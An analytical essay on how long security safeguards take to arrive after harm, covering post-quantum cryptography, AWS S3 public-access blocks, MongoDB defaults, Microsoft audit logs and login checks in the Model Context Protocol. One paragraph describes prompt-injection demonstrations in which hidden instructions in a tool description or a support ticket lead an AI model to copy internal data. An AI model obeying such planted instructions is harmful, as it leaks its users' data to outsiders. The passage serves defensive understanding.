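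Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in supporting faster migration.

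None of these announcements named the affected methods. Tsai (2026) collected early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family that includes X25519, were probably broken or much weaker than expected. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum hardware. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another widely used method, was affected.

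If Valsorda is right, the danger came from AI-assisted mathematics rather than the quantum computers people had prepared for. NIST had already published standards for replacement methods, based on different mathematics, nearly 28 months earlier. Without two decades of concern about quantum computers, there might have been no replacement ready when these weaknesses became known.

Many people already had part of the protection. InfoQ (2025) reported that the share of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network with quantum-resistant encryption rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to about half by the end of that year. It became a majority in the last week of October, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The share had passed 65% by April 2026. By December it had reached 73% of human connections, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum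 upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

But 73% is an incomplete measure of the internet's safety. It covers only connections between browsers and one company's network, Cloudflare's, and leaves out automated traffic, such as one program calling another. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the website's own server, and that connection may use a different method.

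The larger gap is in certificates, because even the protected connections still use older methods to prove a website's identity. Engineers dealt with key agreement first because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it later, whereas someone forging a certificate must break the signature while it is still in use. The new signatures are also large. The smallest version of ML-DSA needs 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older method, and one connection may carry several signatures. Leaving certificates until later made sense when the expected threat was a distant quantum computer, but it is riskier if ordinary computers can exploit the weaknesses.

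Vendors have since moved their deadlines forward. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full protection from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research, and aims to be ready to issue the new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found the weaknesses, moved their own migrations from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They had therefore planned to keep using older cryptography for years, even though a standard replacement had been available since 2024.

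| Safeguard | Date | First known realised harm | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site Isolation, optional (measured against Spectre) | December 2017 | none known | below −107 |
| Site Isolation, default on desktop | 11 July 2018 | none known | below −100 |
| Rust in Android's system code | October 2021 | August 2011 on Android; November 1988 on any system | 122; 395 |
| Quantum-resistant key agreement, default in desktop Chrome | April 2024 | none known | below −31 |
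| Quantum-resistant website certificates at Cloudflare | planned by the end of March 2027 | none known | not yet known |

The bounds for encryption are less reliable than the others. A government that could read its rivals' messages would keep quiet about it, so there could already be a first victim without anyone knowing. The lag is also measured from the day someone decrypts a message, but the sender can no longer protect the message once someone has recorded it. The safeguard therefore can't protect traffic that spies collected in 2015.

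### Early safeguards that failed

Successful early safeguards are easier to find than failed ones, because a company has little reason to announce that it spent two years defending against an attack that never came. Its competitors may then repeat the mistake. Google's engineers, by contrast, had a success to report when they wrote a paper about Site Isolation after Spectre.

NIST's competition is a useful exception because it made the failures public. One entry, SIKE, looked attractive because its keys were small. Google and Cloudflare tried it on real web traffic in 2019. That November, Amazon's cloud business offered it as an option for connections to the service that stores customers' encryption keys. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour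 on a single processor core.

SIKE was available years before any quantum computer could threaten the connections it protected, so it would have looked like a success if judged only by its lag, but it turned out to be useless. No customer is known to have been harmed, because Google, Cloudflare and Amazon had all combined it with an established method. The companies lost engineering time and some speed.

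Other proposals have failed. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke one version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature method. The researchers found the attack with an AI model in July 2026, before it affected any production system. Competitions exist partly to expose weak proposals, so these results are also evidence that public testing works.

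ML-KEM and ML-DSA could have hidden weaknesses too. Shortly before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind both standards. According to Otto, the company reported no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) responds that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and take longer than the life of the galaxy. Anthropic's results are unrelated to the weaknesses announced on 5 December, but they are a good reason to keep using combined methods where possible and to build systems that can change their encryption again.

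### When early building is likely

Four conditions could help to explain why these safeguards came early, though each case meets only some of them.

| Condition | Site Isolation | Rust in Android | Quantum-resistant encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long building time | about five years | several years, continuing | ten years since NIST's call, continuing |
| Vendor controls the whole product | yes | mostly, but other phone makers deliver many updates | no, both ends must support it |
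| Forecastable threat | renderer errors yes, Spectre no | yes, from long experience | quantum attack yes, the 2026 findings apparently no |
| Official deadline | none | none | yes, since 2022 |

A vendor has to start early on a safeguard that takes years to build, because if it waits for the attack, it will spend those years unprotected, as Mozilla partly did. A long build also makes forecasting harder, since the threat may change before the work is finished. Google's engineers reduced this problem by moving valuable data out of the attacker's reach instead of trying to block each method of stealing it, so the design still worked when a new method appeared. Rust similarly prevents a whole class of errors. Such general defences partly answer Wildavsky's objection that people predict dangers badly, because a vendor can benefit from them even if it predicted the wrong attack.

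A vendor that controls the product can finish deploying a safeguard. Google could try Site Isolation on a small percentage of users, fix what broke and then switch it on for almost everyone through an ordinary update. Cloudflare switched on its side of the new key agreement in 2022, but this protected a connection only if the visitor's browser supported it too. Certificates need even more cooperation, from issuers, browsers and websites, and they are further behind.

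Vendors can more easily justify the expense of a safeguard when the threat is predictable. Shor's result showed exactly which encryption methods would fail, though nobody knew when. Encryption also meets neither of Barth and colleagues' conditions for learning from attacks, because a stolen archive may do irreparable damage and vendors cannot quickly move their effort to a replacement that takes ten years to install.

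The evidence is weakest for official deadlines. Site Isolation and Rust had no such deadline, and Google first tested quantum-resistant encryption six years before the government set its 2035 target. Deadlines probably matter more for the many organisations that would not act unprompted, since a supplier to national security agencies now loses sales if it is late. But the sharpest schedule changes in 2026, at Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI, followed new evidence of danger.

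Google also had the money to pay hundreds of contributors for years without selling Site Isolation to anyone, and the extra memory it used was on users' computers. A start-up that needs its next customer within months cannot easily fund such work.

Chip makers have a particularly strong reason to build safeguards early. The NSA warned that the cryptography a device uses to check its startup software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so customers may have to replace the hardware if the cryptography proves weak.

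## Cloud safeguards that customers had to switch on

Google could turn on Site Isolation for almost every desktop user through an ordinary update. Cloud and database vendors can also change their products through updates, but they leave many security settings to customers, who may not know a setting exists or may have to pay for it. Some customers of Amazon, MongoDB and Microsoft lost control of data or could not trace a theft, although a setting or paid feature that would have helped already existed.

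### Public storage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a storage service called S3, in which customers keep files in containers known as buckets. New buckets have always been private, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. A customer who wants to host a website can open a bucket to the whole internet with a policy or with an access list attached to the bucket or a single file. Because these two sets of rules overlap, people could easily make private files public by mistake.

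AWS had years of warning that customers' storage buckets were being left open to the public. In March 2013 the security firm Rapid7 checked 12,328 buckets and found 1,951 of them open. In June 2017 a researcher found records on about 198 million American voters in a bucket that Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican Party, had left public. Fortune (2018) reported that anyone could have copied 137 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords, from open storage belonging to the consulting firm Accenture.

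Researchers found these files and told the owners. TechTarget noted that nobody knew how many of the exposures had led to crimes, so counting the lag from 2017 means counting from a loss of privacy rather than a proven theft.

In November 2017 AWS added an orange label that marked public buckets, but the leaks continued. In August 2018 a researcher found several terabytes of photographs in a public bucket belonging to Spyfone, which sold surveillance software to parents. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concluded that none of the 2017 measures "seemed to work". One likely reason is that a label helps only someone who looks at the page it appears on.

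AWS launched a stronger measure, Block Public Access, with four switches on 15 November 2018 (AWS, 2018). The first rejects new access lists that grant public access, the second ignores existing ones, and the third rejects new public policies. If a bucket already has a public policy, the fourth lets only the bucket's owner and AWS's own services access it. An administrator can apply all four to a whole account, and a single bucket's settings cannot override them.

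Customers had to turn on the account-wide block themselves. AWS turned on the block by default for new buckets created through its website, but not for those that companies created with programs and templates. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced in December 2022 that those buckets would get it too. The new default began to take effect on 5 April 2023 and covered every region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023). It therefore reached buckets created by programs almost 53 months after it reached those created through the website.

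The change did not affect existing buckets, and customers can still remove the block from new ones. AWS could hardly make the block compulsory, because some customers use public buckets to host websites.

### Databases open to the internet

MongoDB is a database program that developers install on their own or rented servers. Early versions accepted connections from any network without a password, so anyone on the internet could read or delete the data on an unprotected server. Developers could prevent this with one line in the configuration file that limited connections to those from the computer MongoDB ran on.

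Users asked for that line to be the default. McCallum (2011) added it to the MongoDB package for Fedora, a version of Linux, in March 2011. Roman Shtylman asked the company in February 2012 to do the same in its own package for Debian, another version of Linux, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!* by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

The company made the change in version 2.6, released in April 2014, but according to MongoDB's manual, the change covered only the official packages for the Red Hat and Debian families of Linux. People who installed the program in other ways still got the open setting. The company also kept updating the older 2.4 series, and Shodan found that a release from April 2015 still accepted outside connections by default.

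A safe default can also disappear by accident. Brown's *MongoDB Security & Defaults* (2015) records that a Fedora maintainer removed McCallum's line while tidying the configuration file, because he had misread the manual. He restored it in February 2015.

Shodan counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015. By December there were at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was 3.0.7, which was newer than the first packages with a safe default. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* suggested that users had changed the default or had upgraded MongoDB and kept their old configuration files. Some may instead have installed 3.0.7 without the official packages, in which case their databases were open from the start.

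In the last days of 2016, criminals began deleting the contents of open databases and leaving ransom notes. They hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. *Hands Off my Database* (2019) traced only 160 ransom payments, totalling 26.35 bitcoin, then worth roughly $25,000.

MongoDB (2017) announced version 3.6 on 8 November 2017. From that version on, every form of the program accepted only local connections by default. SecurityWeek linked the company's new measures to a second wave of attacks that September. But MongoDB had put the change into a development version before those attacks, so the first wave more likely prompted it.

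New defaults can be slow to reach the servers in use. *All your (data)base are belong to us* (Van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examined 60,427 servers that ransom gangs attacked between 2021 and 2024. Two-thirds of them ran Elasticsearch, a search database whose makers introduced strong default logins in February 2022. Two and a half years later, only 7.6% of Elasticsearch servers ran a version with that protection.

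Some users also undo safe settings. In the same study, 11% of attacked Elasticsearch servers and 98% of attacked MySQL servers ran versions with safer installation procedures. The researchers put decoy MySQL databases online without a password, and criminals wiped them after an average of 14 hours.

### The log that Microsoft sold separately

Microsoft's audit logs can help a customer notice a break-in and work out what the intruders took, but they do not keep intruders out. One log, MailItemsAccessed, records when someone opens a message in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft announced it in January 2019 and halted its release that March. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Report MailItemsAccessed Audit Events* (2020) reports that the log then returned as a feature of more expensive licences.

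In May 2023 a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, began reading mail in Exchange Online. It forged login tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that its systems also accepted the forged tokens for company and government mail. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to investigate major incidents, examined the intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people.

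The State Department discovered the theft in mid-June, before Microsoft did. The department paid for the fuller logs, and its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. By then the intruders had been in some mailboxes for weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Commerce Department did not have the expensive licence. Microsoft turned on the fuller logs for the department after the theft, but had never collected the earlier records. Microsoft first told the department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but other logs it supplied later showed that the intruders had been reading the department's mail since 6 June. British investigators could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity either, because the British victims lacked the fuller logs.

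The log alone would not have exposed the intruders. The board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would find this difficult. State Department staff had three years' experience of investigating unusual mailbox access. For most victims, free logs would have been more useful for establishing what they had lost than for detecting the intrusion.

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July 2023. Eight days later, its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers the email log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. Jen Easterly, the director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in the announcement that CISA and Microsoft had been working on this "for over a year". So the government had begun asking before the theft, but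 Microsoft agreed only afterwards.

According to CISA, Microsoft began turning on the wider logs automatically for all civilian federal agencies in February 2024, whatever licence they had. Other standard customers started to receive them that spring. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) found that these customers' administrators still had to run a command to enable the new settings on their mailboxes, which premium customers did not have to do.

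### How long each stage took

The table gives lags in months. The starting dates are 12 June 2017 for S3, when the researcher found the voter records; 27 December 2016 for MongoDB's ransom wave; 15 May 2023 for the Exchange intrusion; and, as before, 14 April 2024 for Snowflake's multi-factor authentication (MFA).

| Safeguard | Optional | Default | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 block on public access | 17.1 | 17.1 for buckets created on the website; 69.8 to 70.5 for all new buckets | never |
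| MongoDB, local connections only | −69.3 or earlier | −32.6 in official Linux packages; 10.4 in every form | never |
| Microsoft's email access log | −38.3 or earlier with a premium licence; about 12 without | about 9 for federal agencies | never |
| Snowflake's MFA | −96.0 or earlier | 5.8 for new accounts, as announced; 9.3 to 10.0 by the release record | 27.6 to 30.6, as scheduled |

The MongoDB, Microsoft and Snowflake safeguards were all available years before the harm. S3 is an exception if its safeguard is taken to be the block, which was a second layer that guarded against customers' mistakes. But S3 buckets were private from the start, and if that counts as the safeguard, S3's default lag is negative too.

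Of the defaults in the table, only MongoDB's safer Linux packages clearly came before criminals began attacking, and tens of thousands of databases were still open when the attacks started. A negative lag for a default can therefore be misleading if the default covers only some ways of installing a product, or if older installations keep their previous settings.

### Why vendors leave safeguards off

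A stricter default can break working systems. AWS (2022) warned customers that they might have to update their scripts and templates before the S3 change. MongoDB's new default disrupted its own engineers' tests, which ran several copies of the database on one machine and connected them through the machine's public address. The change cut the copies off from one another. MongoDB's *Make JSTests use the localhost network interface* records that the engineers had to restore the open setting in many places.

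Customers whose systems break may ask the vendor for help or find an unsafe way around the problem. Ayende's *Database security and defaults*, by the maker of RavenDB, a rival database, cites a user who asked why MongoDB worked with the open setting but not the local one. The open setting solves that user's problem immediately, but the danger may not become apparent for years. None of these vendors has published what it spends answering such questions, so support costs are a plausible but unproven reason for caution.

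Microsoft also had revenue to protect. When a congressman asked in February 2021 about charging extra for logs, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that it was a for-profit company. There was also a technical argument for charging, because recording every opened message creates a huge amount of data. Office 365 for IT Pros called it sensible to avoid that load for customers who might never look at the log. But Microsoft later gave the same records to standard customers, so the load was evidently manageable. It still charges for longer storage and faster access.

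Finally, customers ask for time, as Snowflake's did before it made MFA compulsory. The largest cloud companies have also phased in MFA requirements. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure would require MFA from some or all customers by the end of 2025, with some mandates starting in 2023. Phasing in a requirement gives customers time to fix their systems, but leaves the weakest accounts exposed in the meantime.

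### Who is responsible for a setting

Cloud vendors say they share responsibility for security with their customers. The vendor protects its buildings, machines and software, while the customer protects its data, accounts and settings. This division makes sense because AWS cannot know whether a company means to publish a particular file. For this reason, TechTarget called the S3 leaks "not Amazon's fault".

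Ottenheimer's *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* quotes MongoDB's technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, making a similar argument about people who open a database to the network without requiring a login: "We can't help you at that point."

RavenDB will not start on a production server unless the owner has required a login, a choice MongoDB could also have made. Ayende, RavenDB's maker, concedes that running without a login is sometimes legitimate, so the rule inconveniences a few customers to protect the rest.

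A vendor can also see a pattern that no single customer can. When many companies expose their buckets through the same mistake for years, the product's design is probably contributing, and the vendor can fix it once for everyone. This does not make the vendor to blame for each leak, but it can often prevent the next one with less effort than anyone else.

The vendors are harder to defend in the Exchange theft, because the key and the faulty check were both Microsoft's. Customers could not have prevented the forgery, and most had not bought the log they needed to see it. The Cyber Safety Review Board said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs and keep them for at least six months. It also wanted vendors to take responsibility for their customers' security, and quoted a national strategy's statement that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

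### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA asked vendors to accept more of this burden voluntarily. On 8 May 2024 it launched the Secure by Design pledge for makers of business software and cloud services. The first 68 signers included AWS, Google and Microsoft. Snowflake joined in late July, and more than 250 companies had signed by early 2025.

Each company promised to work towards seven goals and show measurable progress within a year:

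- wider use of MFA
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy for outsiders who report flaws
- fuller public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers investigating a break-in

The last goal covers logs like the one Microsoft had sold separately. None of the seven goals directly covers a bucket or database that a customer leaves open to the internet.

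The pledge had no legal force. CISA suggested ways to measure progress but left the choice to each company, so there is no common measure for comparing companies. A company could report a new default without saying how many customers the default protected, as Snowflake did with MFA.

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the officials who had led the Secure by Design campaign, left CISA in April 2025. The pledge covered one year, which ended in May 2025 for the first signers and in July for Snowflake. By 2026 these companies had no remaining commitments under it, even if most of their customers still had a safeguard switched off. Snowflake's final deadline for compulsory MFA came more than a year after its pledge period ended, and the company was free to postpone it.

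## Login checks in the Model Context Protocol, 2024 to 2026

Many servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are open to anyone on the internet, as early MongoDB databases were. The first version of the protocol had no standard login check, and later versions have one that developers may leave out.

### How a stranger can use an open server

An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as a chat assistant or coding tool, that connects the model to servers, which are programs that offer tools. A server for a customer database might have one tool that searches for a customer and another that deletes a record. The client requests a list of the server's tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result for the model to read.

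At first, people downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own computers, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. A local server can do without a login check because outsiders cannot reach it over a network. A remote server has a web address and may serve thousands of people. Without a login check, anyone who finds the address can list and use the server's tools.

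Someone who can use an MCP server without logging in usually doesn't need a password for the database behind it either, because the server already holds one. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes about 90 servers, found in April 2026, with tools named "run_command", "shell_exec" or similar. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, read the servers' tool lists but did not try the tools. Some of the servers may have been tests or decoys.

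### From no scheme to an optional one

The protocol's first specification, dated 5 November 2024, covered neither authentication, which establishes who is calling, nor authorization, which determines what the caller may do. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) said that developers could agree on their own methods and invited them to help shape a common one.

Developers soon asked for login checks. In a GitHub discussion titled *Authentication*, one developer pointed out that many integrations would need a login. The project team replied that it had thought about the problem, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". The team sketched its own design and worried that it looked too much like OAuth, an existing standard. Several participants argued for using OAuth itself, and one drafted a proposal. The developer who started the discussion had also heard that Anthropic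 was working on secure remote servers, so the company might have added a login scheme without being asked.

With OAuth, a user signs in at a trusted login service, which gives the user's program a temporary token instead of the password. The program sends the token with each request, and the server checks that the token is valid and permits the requested action.

The Model Context Protocol changelog for 26 March 2025 lists a new authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, but the specification of that date marks authorization as "OPTIONAL" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Developers who adopted the framework had to encrypt connections to the login service, reject invalid tokens and use a one-time code that stops a thief from using an intercepted login. The specification only recommended expiring tokens and automatic registration of new clients. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication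 Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory for logins over the web from this version on, but developers could still run a server with no login.

The revision of 18 June 2025 addressed malicious servers. If a user connected to a fake server, its operator could take the token the client presented and try it at a real service. Clients now had to name the server they wanted a token for, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Servers also had to check that each token was meant for them, as Zhou and colleagues note. The framework as a whole remained optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

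On 25 November 2025 the maintainers mostly made the framework easier to use. According to the changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), a client could now request extra permissions as it needed them instead of requesting them all at the start. The maintainers also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, using a web address that holds their details. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) still marks the login check as optional.

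The latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, addresses an attack that tricks a client into sending one login service's code to another. The changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires clients to check the name of the service that issued a code, if the response includes that name. Clients also may not reuse one login service's credentials at another. Login services "should" include their name, and the maintainers expect to make this mandatory later. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization itself optional.

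The three revisions since March 2025 have therefore made logins safer on servers that have them, without requiring any server to have one. It is reasonable to argue that logins should be optional, since a public weather service doesn't need to know who is using it, just as some AWS customers want their storage buckets open to everyone. The maintainers also cannot switch off a server that ignores the specification they publish. But they could have made logins the default and asked developers to take a deliberate step to open a server, as AWS eventually did with its buckets.

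### The first attacks and the first losses

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a malicious server hid instructions to the model in a tool's description. A June demonstration targeted the software company Atlassian's MCP server. As Willison (2025) summarised it, an outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. An employee then asks an AI model to handle the ticket, and the model follows the instructions with the employee's permissions, copying internal data to where the outsider can read it. A login check doesn't prevent this because the employee has logged in properly.

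The first known exposure of real customers' data happened at Asana, which makes project-management software. The company released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 with a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another. According to UpGuard, Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and notified customers on 16 June. The exposure may have included comments and uploaded files and affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

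Asana attributed the exposure to its own bug, not to an intruder, and there is no public evidence that anyone misused the data. The exposure counts as a loss of privacy, like those from public S3 buckets. A login check alone would not have prevented it, because the bug was in how the server decided which data each user could see.

The first known attacks on a server with a missing login check came in March 2026. They targeted nginx-ui, a program for managing the widely used nginx web server through a browser. Its developers had recently added MCP and left out one function call, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild*. As a result, a stranger could take over the web server with a single request. A separate setting could restrict which computers could connect, but Rapid7 warned that it admitted all of them by default. SC Media reported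 that the security firm Recorded Future had listed the flaw among those exploited in March. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert of 17 April, *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026), describes the attacks as under way.

The table gives lags in months, measured from both events.

| Stage of the MCP login check | Date | From the Asana exposure (1 May 2025) | From the nginx-ui attacks (March 2026) |
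|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 26 March 2025 | −1.2 | −12.2 to −11.1 |
| Default or compulsory | not by 5 December 2026 | over 19 | over 8 |

The optional framework came first on either count, after users had asked for it. But its lead over attacks on open servers is probably shorter than 11 months. Zhou and colleagues found a company's internal customer database that anyone could query through MCP without logging in. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. This flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue has a 2025 number, so the exposure probably began before the nginx-ui attacks. It is not known whether anyone besides the researchers looked at the records.

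Making login compulsory in the specification might not have protected nginx-ui's users, because the program already had a login check and its developers failed to apply it to the new connection. A test that tried to use each tool without logging in would have been more likely to catch the mistake.

### Counting open servers

Researchers have tried at least three times to measure how many MCP servers strangers can use. The security firm Knostic made the first attempt with a 2025 scan, which Goldberg describes in *Exposing the Unseen*. The paper by Zhou and colleagues followed in May 2026, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported another set of scans that August.

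| Study | How it found servers | Servers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Shodan | 119 of 1,862 | all 119 listed their tools without a login |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) offered tools without a login |
| Padilla | eleven sources, including software registries | 414 of 640 | 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth |

The studies counted different things in different groups of servers, so the last column does not show that security improved greatly and then collapsed.

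Goldberg's team looked for servers that answered an opening message from a caller who had not logged in. A server that required a login at that point would not have been among the 1,862, so it is unsurprising that all 119 in the sample were open. The scan shows that many open servers existed in 2025, but it can't show what share of all servers were open. The team requested lists of tools but did not use any of the tools.

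Zhou and colleagues began with 28,715 addresses and kept the 7,973 that responded as working MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. Besides the servers that needed no login, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. Thirty-two servers classified as using OAuth turned out to need no login, and the sample may be missing servers that refused the first message in an unusual way. Even so, this is the best of the three estimates of how many servers have no login, because the sample is large and includes thousands of protected servers.

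Padilla checked only whether a server used OAuth, and a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. He also excluded servers from the detailed tests if they answered the opening message with a login error, which removed some of the best-protected ones. The 91.8% therefore does not mean that nine in ten MCP servers are open.

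The difference between 40.55% in May and 23% in July does not show that the situation improved, because the second figure comes from a much smaller group of servers that Padilla found by other methods. The population also changes quickly. Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers had disappeared. Many were probably experiments. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data.

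Automated counts of risky servers need even more caution. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) found that existing security scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct.

A login check can also be badly built. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth (by coincidence, the same number as in Goldberg's sample) and found at least one flaw in each. Of these servers, 96.6% had a flaw in how new clients registered automatically. The researchers could test only these 119 from start to finish, so the result may not hold for all 2,428 servers with OAuth. But it suggests that the share of servers with a login overstates the share that are safe.

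New versions of the specification can also take time to reach working servers. In April 2026, Censys found that 89.4% of servers reported the version from March 2025 and only 0.7% reported the one from November 2025. The scan may account for part of that gap, because an MCP server normally replies with the version the client requests if it supports that version. In January, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one.

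### The undefined priority in the March 2026 roadmap

By 2026 Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and core maintainers from several companies set its direction. They published a roadmap in March 2026 with four priorities: remote servers that are easier to run at scale, communication between agents, project governance, and "enterprise readiness".

The last of these covered audit trails, which record who did what; login through a company's existing staff accounts; gateways, the checkpoints through which a company can route its traffic; and settings that work across different applications. The maintainers described this in the Model Context Protocol roadmap as the least defined priority and said that was intentional. They wanted "the people experiencing these challenges to help us define the work". No working group for it existed yet, and they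 invited people who run company systems to start one.

"Deeper security and authorization work" was on a secondary list called "On the Horizon". The maintainers would review proposals for it when they had time, but were not starting such work themselves. One of the two proposals already under review would make a stolen token useless without a matching secret key, and the other would let programs prove their identity without a person logging in.

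The maintainers were willing to act before a disaster. They asked for help with problems that companies already had, and they had added a login scheme the year before. But their plan relied on affected companies to specify the safeguards, so audit trails and company login were largely left to be built on request.

The maintainers had good reasons to refine features after releasing them. In November 2025 they released Tasks, a feature for long-running jobs, as an experiment. Developers using it found that it lacked rules for retrying failed jobs and for deciding how long to keep results. The maintainers wrote that this kind of improvement is possible only after a feature is in use, and they planned to develop other parts of MCP the same way. By July 2026 they had substantially redesigned Tasks, which supports their view that they could not have gotten it right before people used it.

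The history of MCP logins also gives them some support, because more rules at the start could have meant more mistakes to undo. If the team had written its own first sketch into the specification in 2024, developers might have been stuck with an unusual design instead of a tested standard. Even in the scheme it adopted in March 2025, the team recommended automatic client registration, which the maintainers began to phase out in July 2026.

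The maintainers also wanted to keep the core protocol light. A student who connects a model to a calendar has no use for a company's audit rules, and each extra requirement adds work for everyone who writes a client or server. They therefore expected most features for companies to be optional extensions. AWS also argues for keeping connections simple, because MCP is most useful when connecting to a new server is as easy as signing in to a website. It acknowledges that this also makes it easier to connect to a malicious server.

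Applying this method to security is risky because a failed experiment can hurt people outside it. A developer will notice a failed Task and try again, but may never find out that a server has leaked customer records, and the customers can't undo the leak. Barth and colleagues' case for learning from attacks assumed a defender who sees each attack and survives it, but a company without an audit trail may not see the attack.

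Audit trails are also hard to request at the right time. The US Commerce Department got Microsoft's fuller email logs only after the 2023 theft. Companies that use MCP may likewise discover what they should have recorded only when they investigate a break-in. The people named in the companies' records are not represented in a working group.

The maintainers could have defined more themselves, since they called these problems "predictable" in the same roadmap. Although details such as how long to keep a log may well differ between a bank and a games company, almost any investigator would need to know who called which tool, when, and on whose behalf. The maintainers could have proposed a common format for those facts in March and let companies correct it, which is how they developed Tasks.

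Without a standard, a company can still keep its own log at a gateway. This works best when all the traffic passes through one place. It is harder when an agent calls another firm's server, which then calls a third firm's, because each firm may record the request differently or not at all.

### What the maintainers did next

Company login arrived within a few months. Between the 21 May draft and the July release, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers announced on their blog a stable version of the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension. It lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its staff may use, and connects employees to those servers when they first log in. Like the basic login check, it protects only organisations whose clients and servers support it.

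The July release contained six changes to make authorization safer, more than might have been expected given that security was on the secondary list. In the draft announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers explain that the check on login services took little work to add and addressed an attack that is more likely in MCP, where one client deals with many servers. In the final announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they write that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Some of the changes addressed that complaint, for instance by preventing login services from wrongly rejecting programs on people's own computers. The maintainers seem to have acted on both a forecast of attacks and requests from users.

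Security became a main priority on 22 August, when Soria Parra (2026) announced five areas of work in *The New MCP Roadmap*, including agent identity and security for companies. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the existing scheme relies on a person approving access in a browser. But an agent may run in the cloud while its user is away, or hand part of a job to another agent that should have fewer permissions. The planned work now included both security proposals from the March list.

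There has been less progress on audit trails. The July release made two changes that help companies build their own, though neither requires anyone to keep a record. Each web request now carries the tool's name where a gateway can read it without opening the whole message. The maintainers also settled on common names for tracing data, so that a company can follow one request from the AI application to the server and on to anything the server calls.

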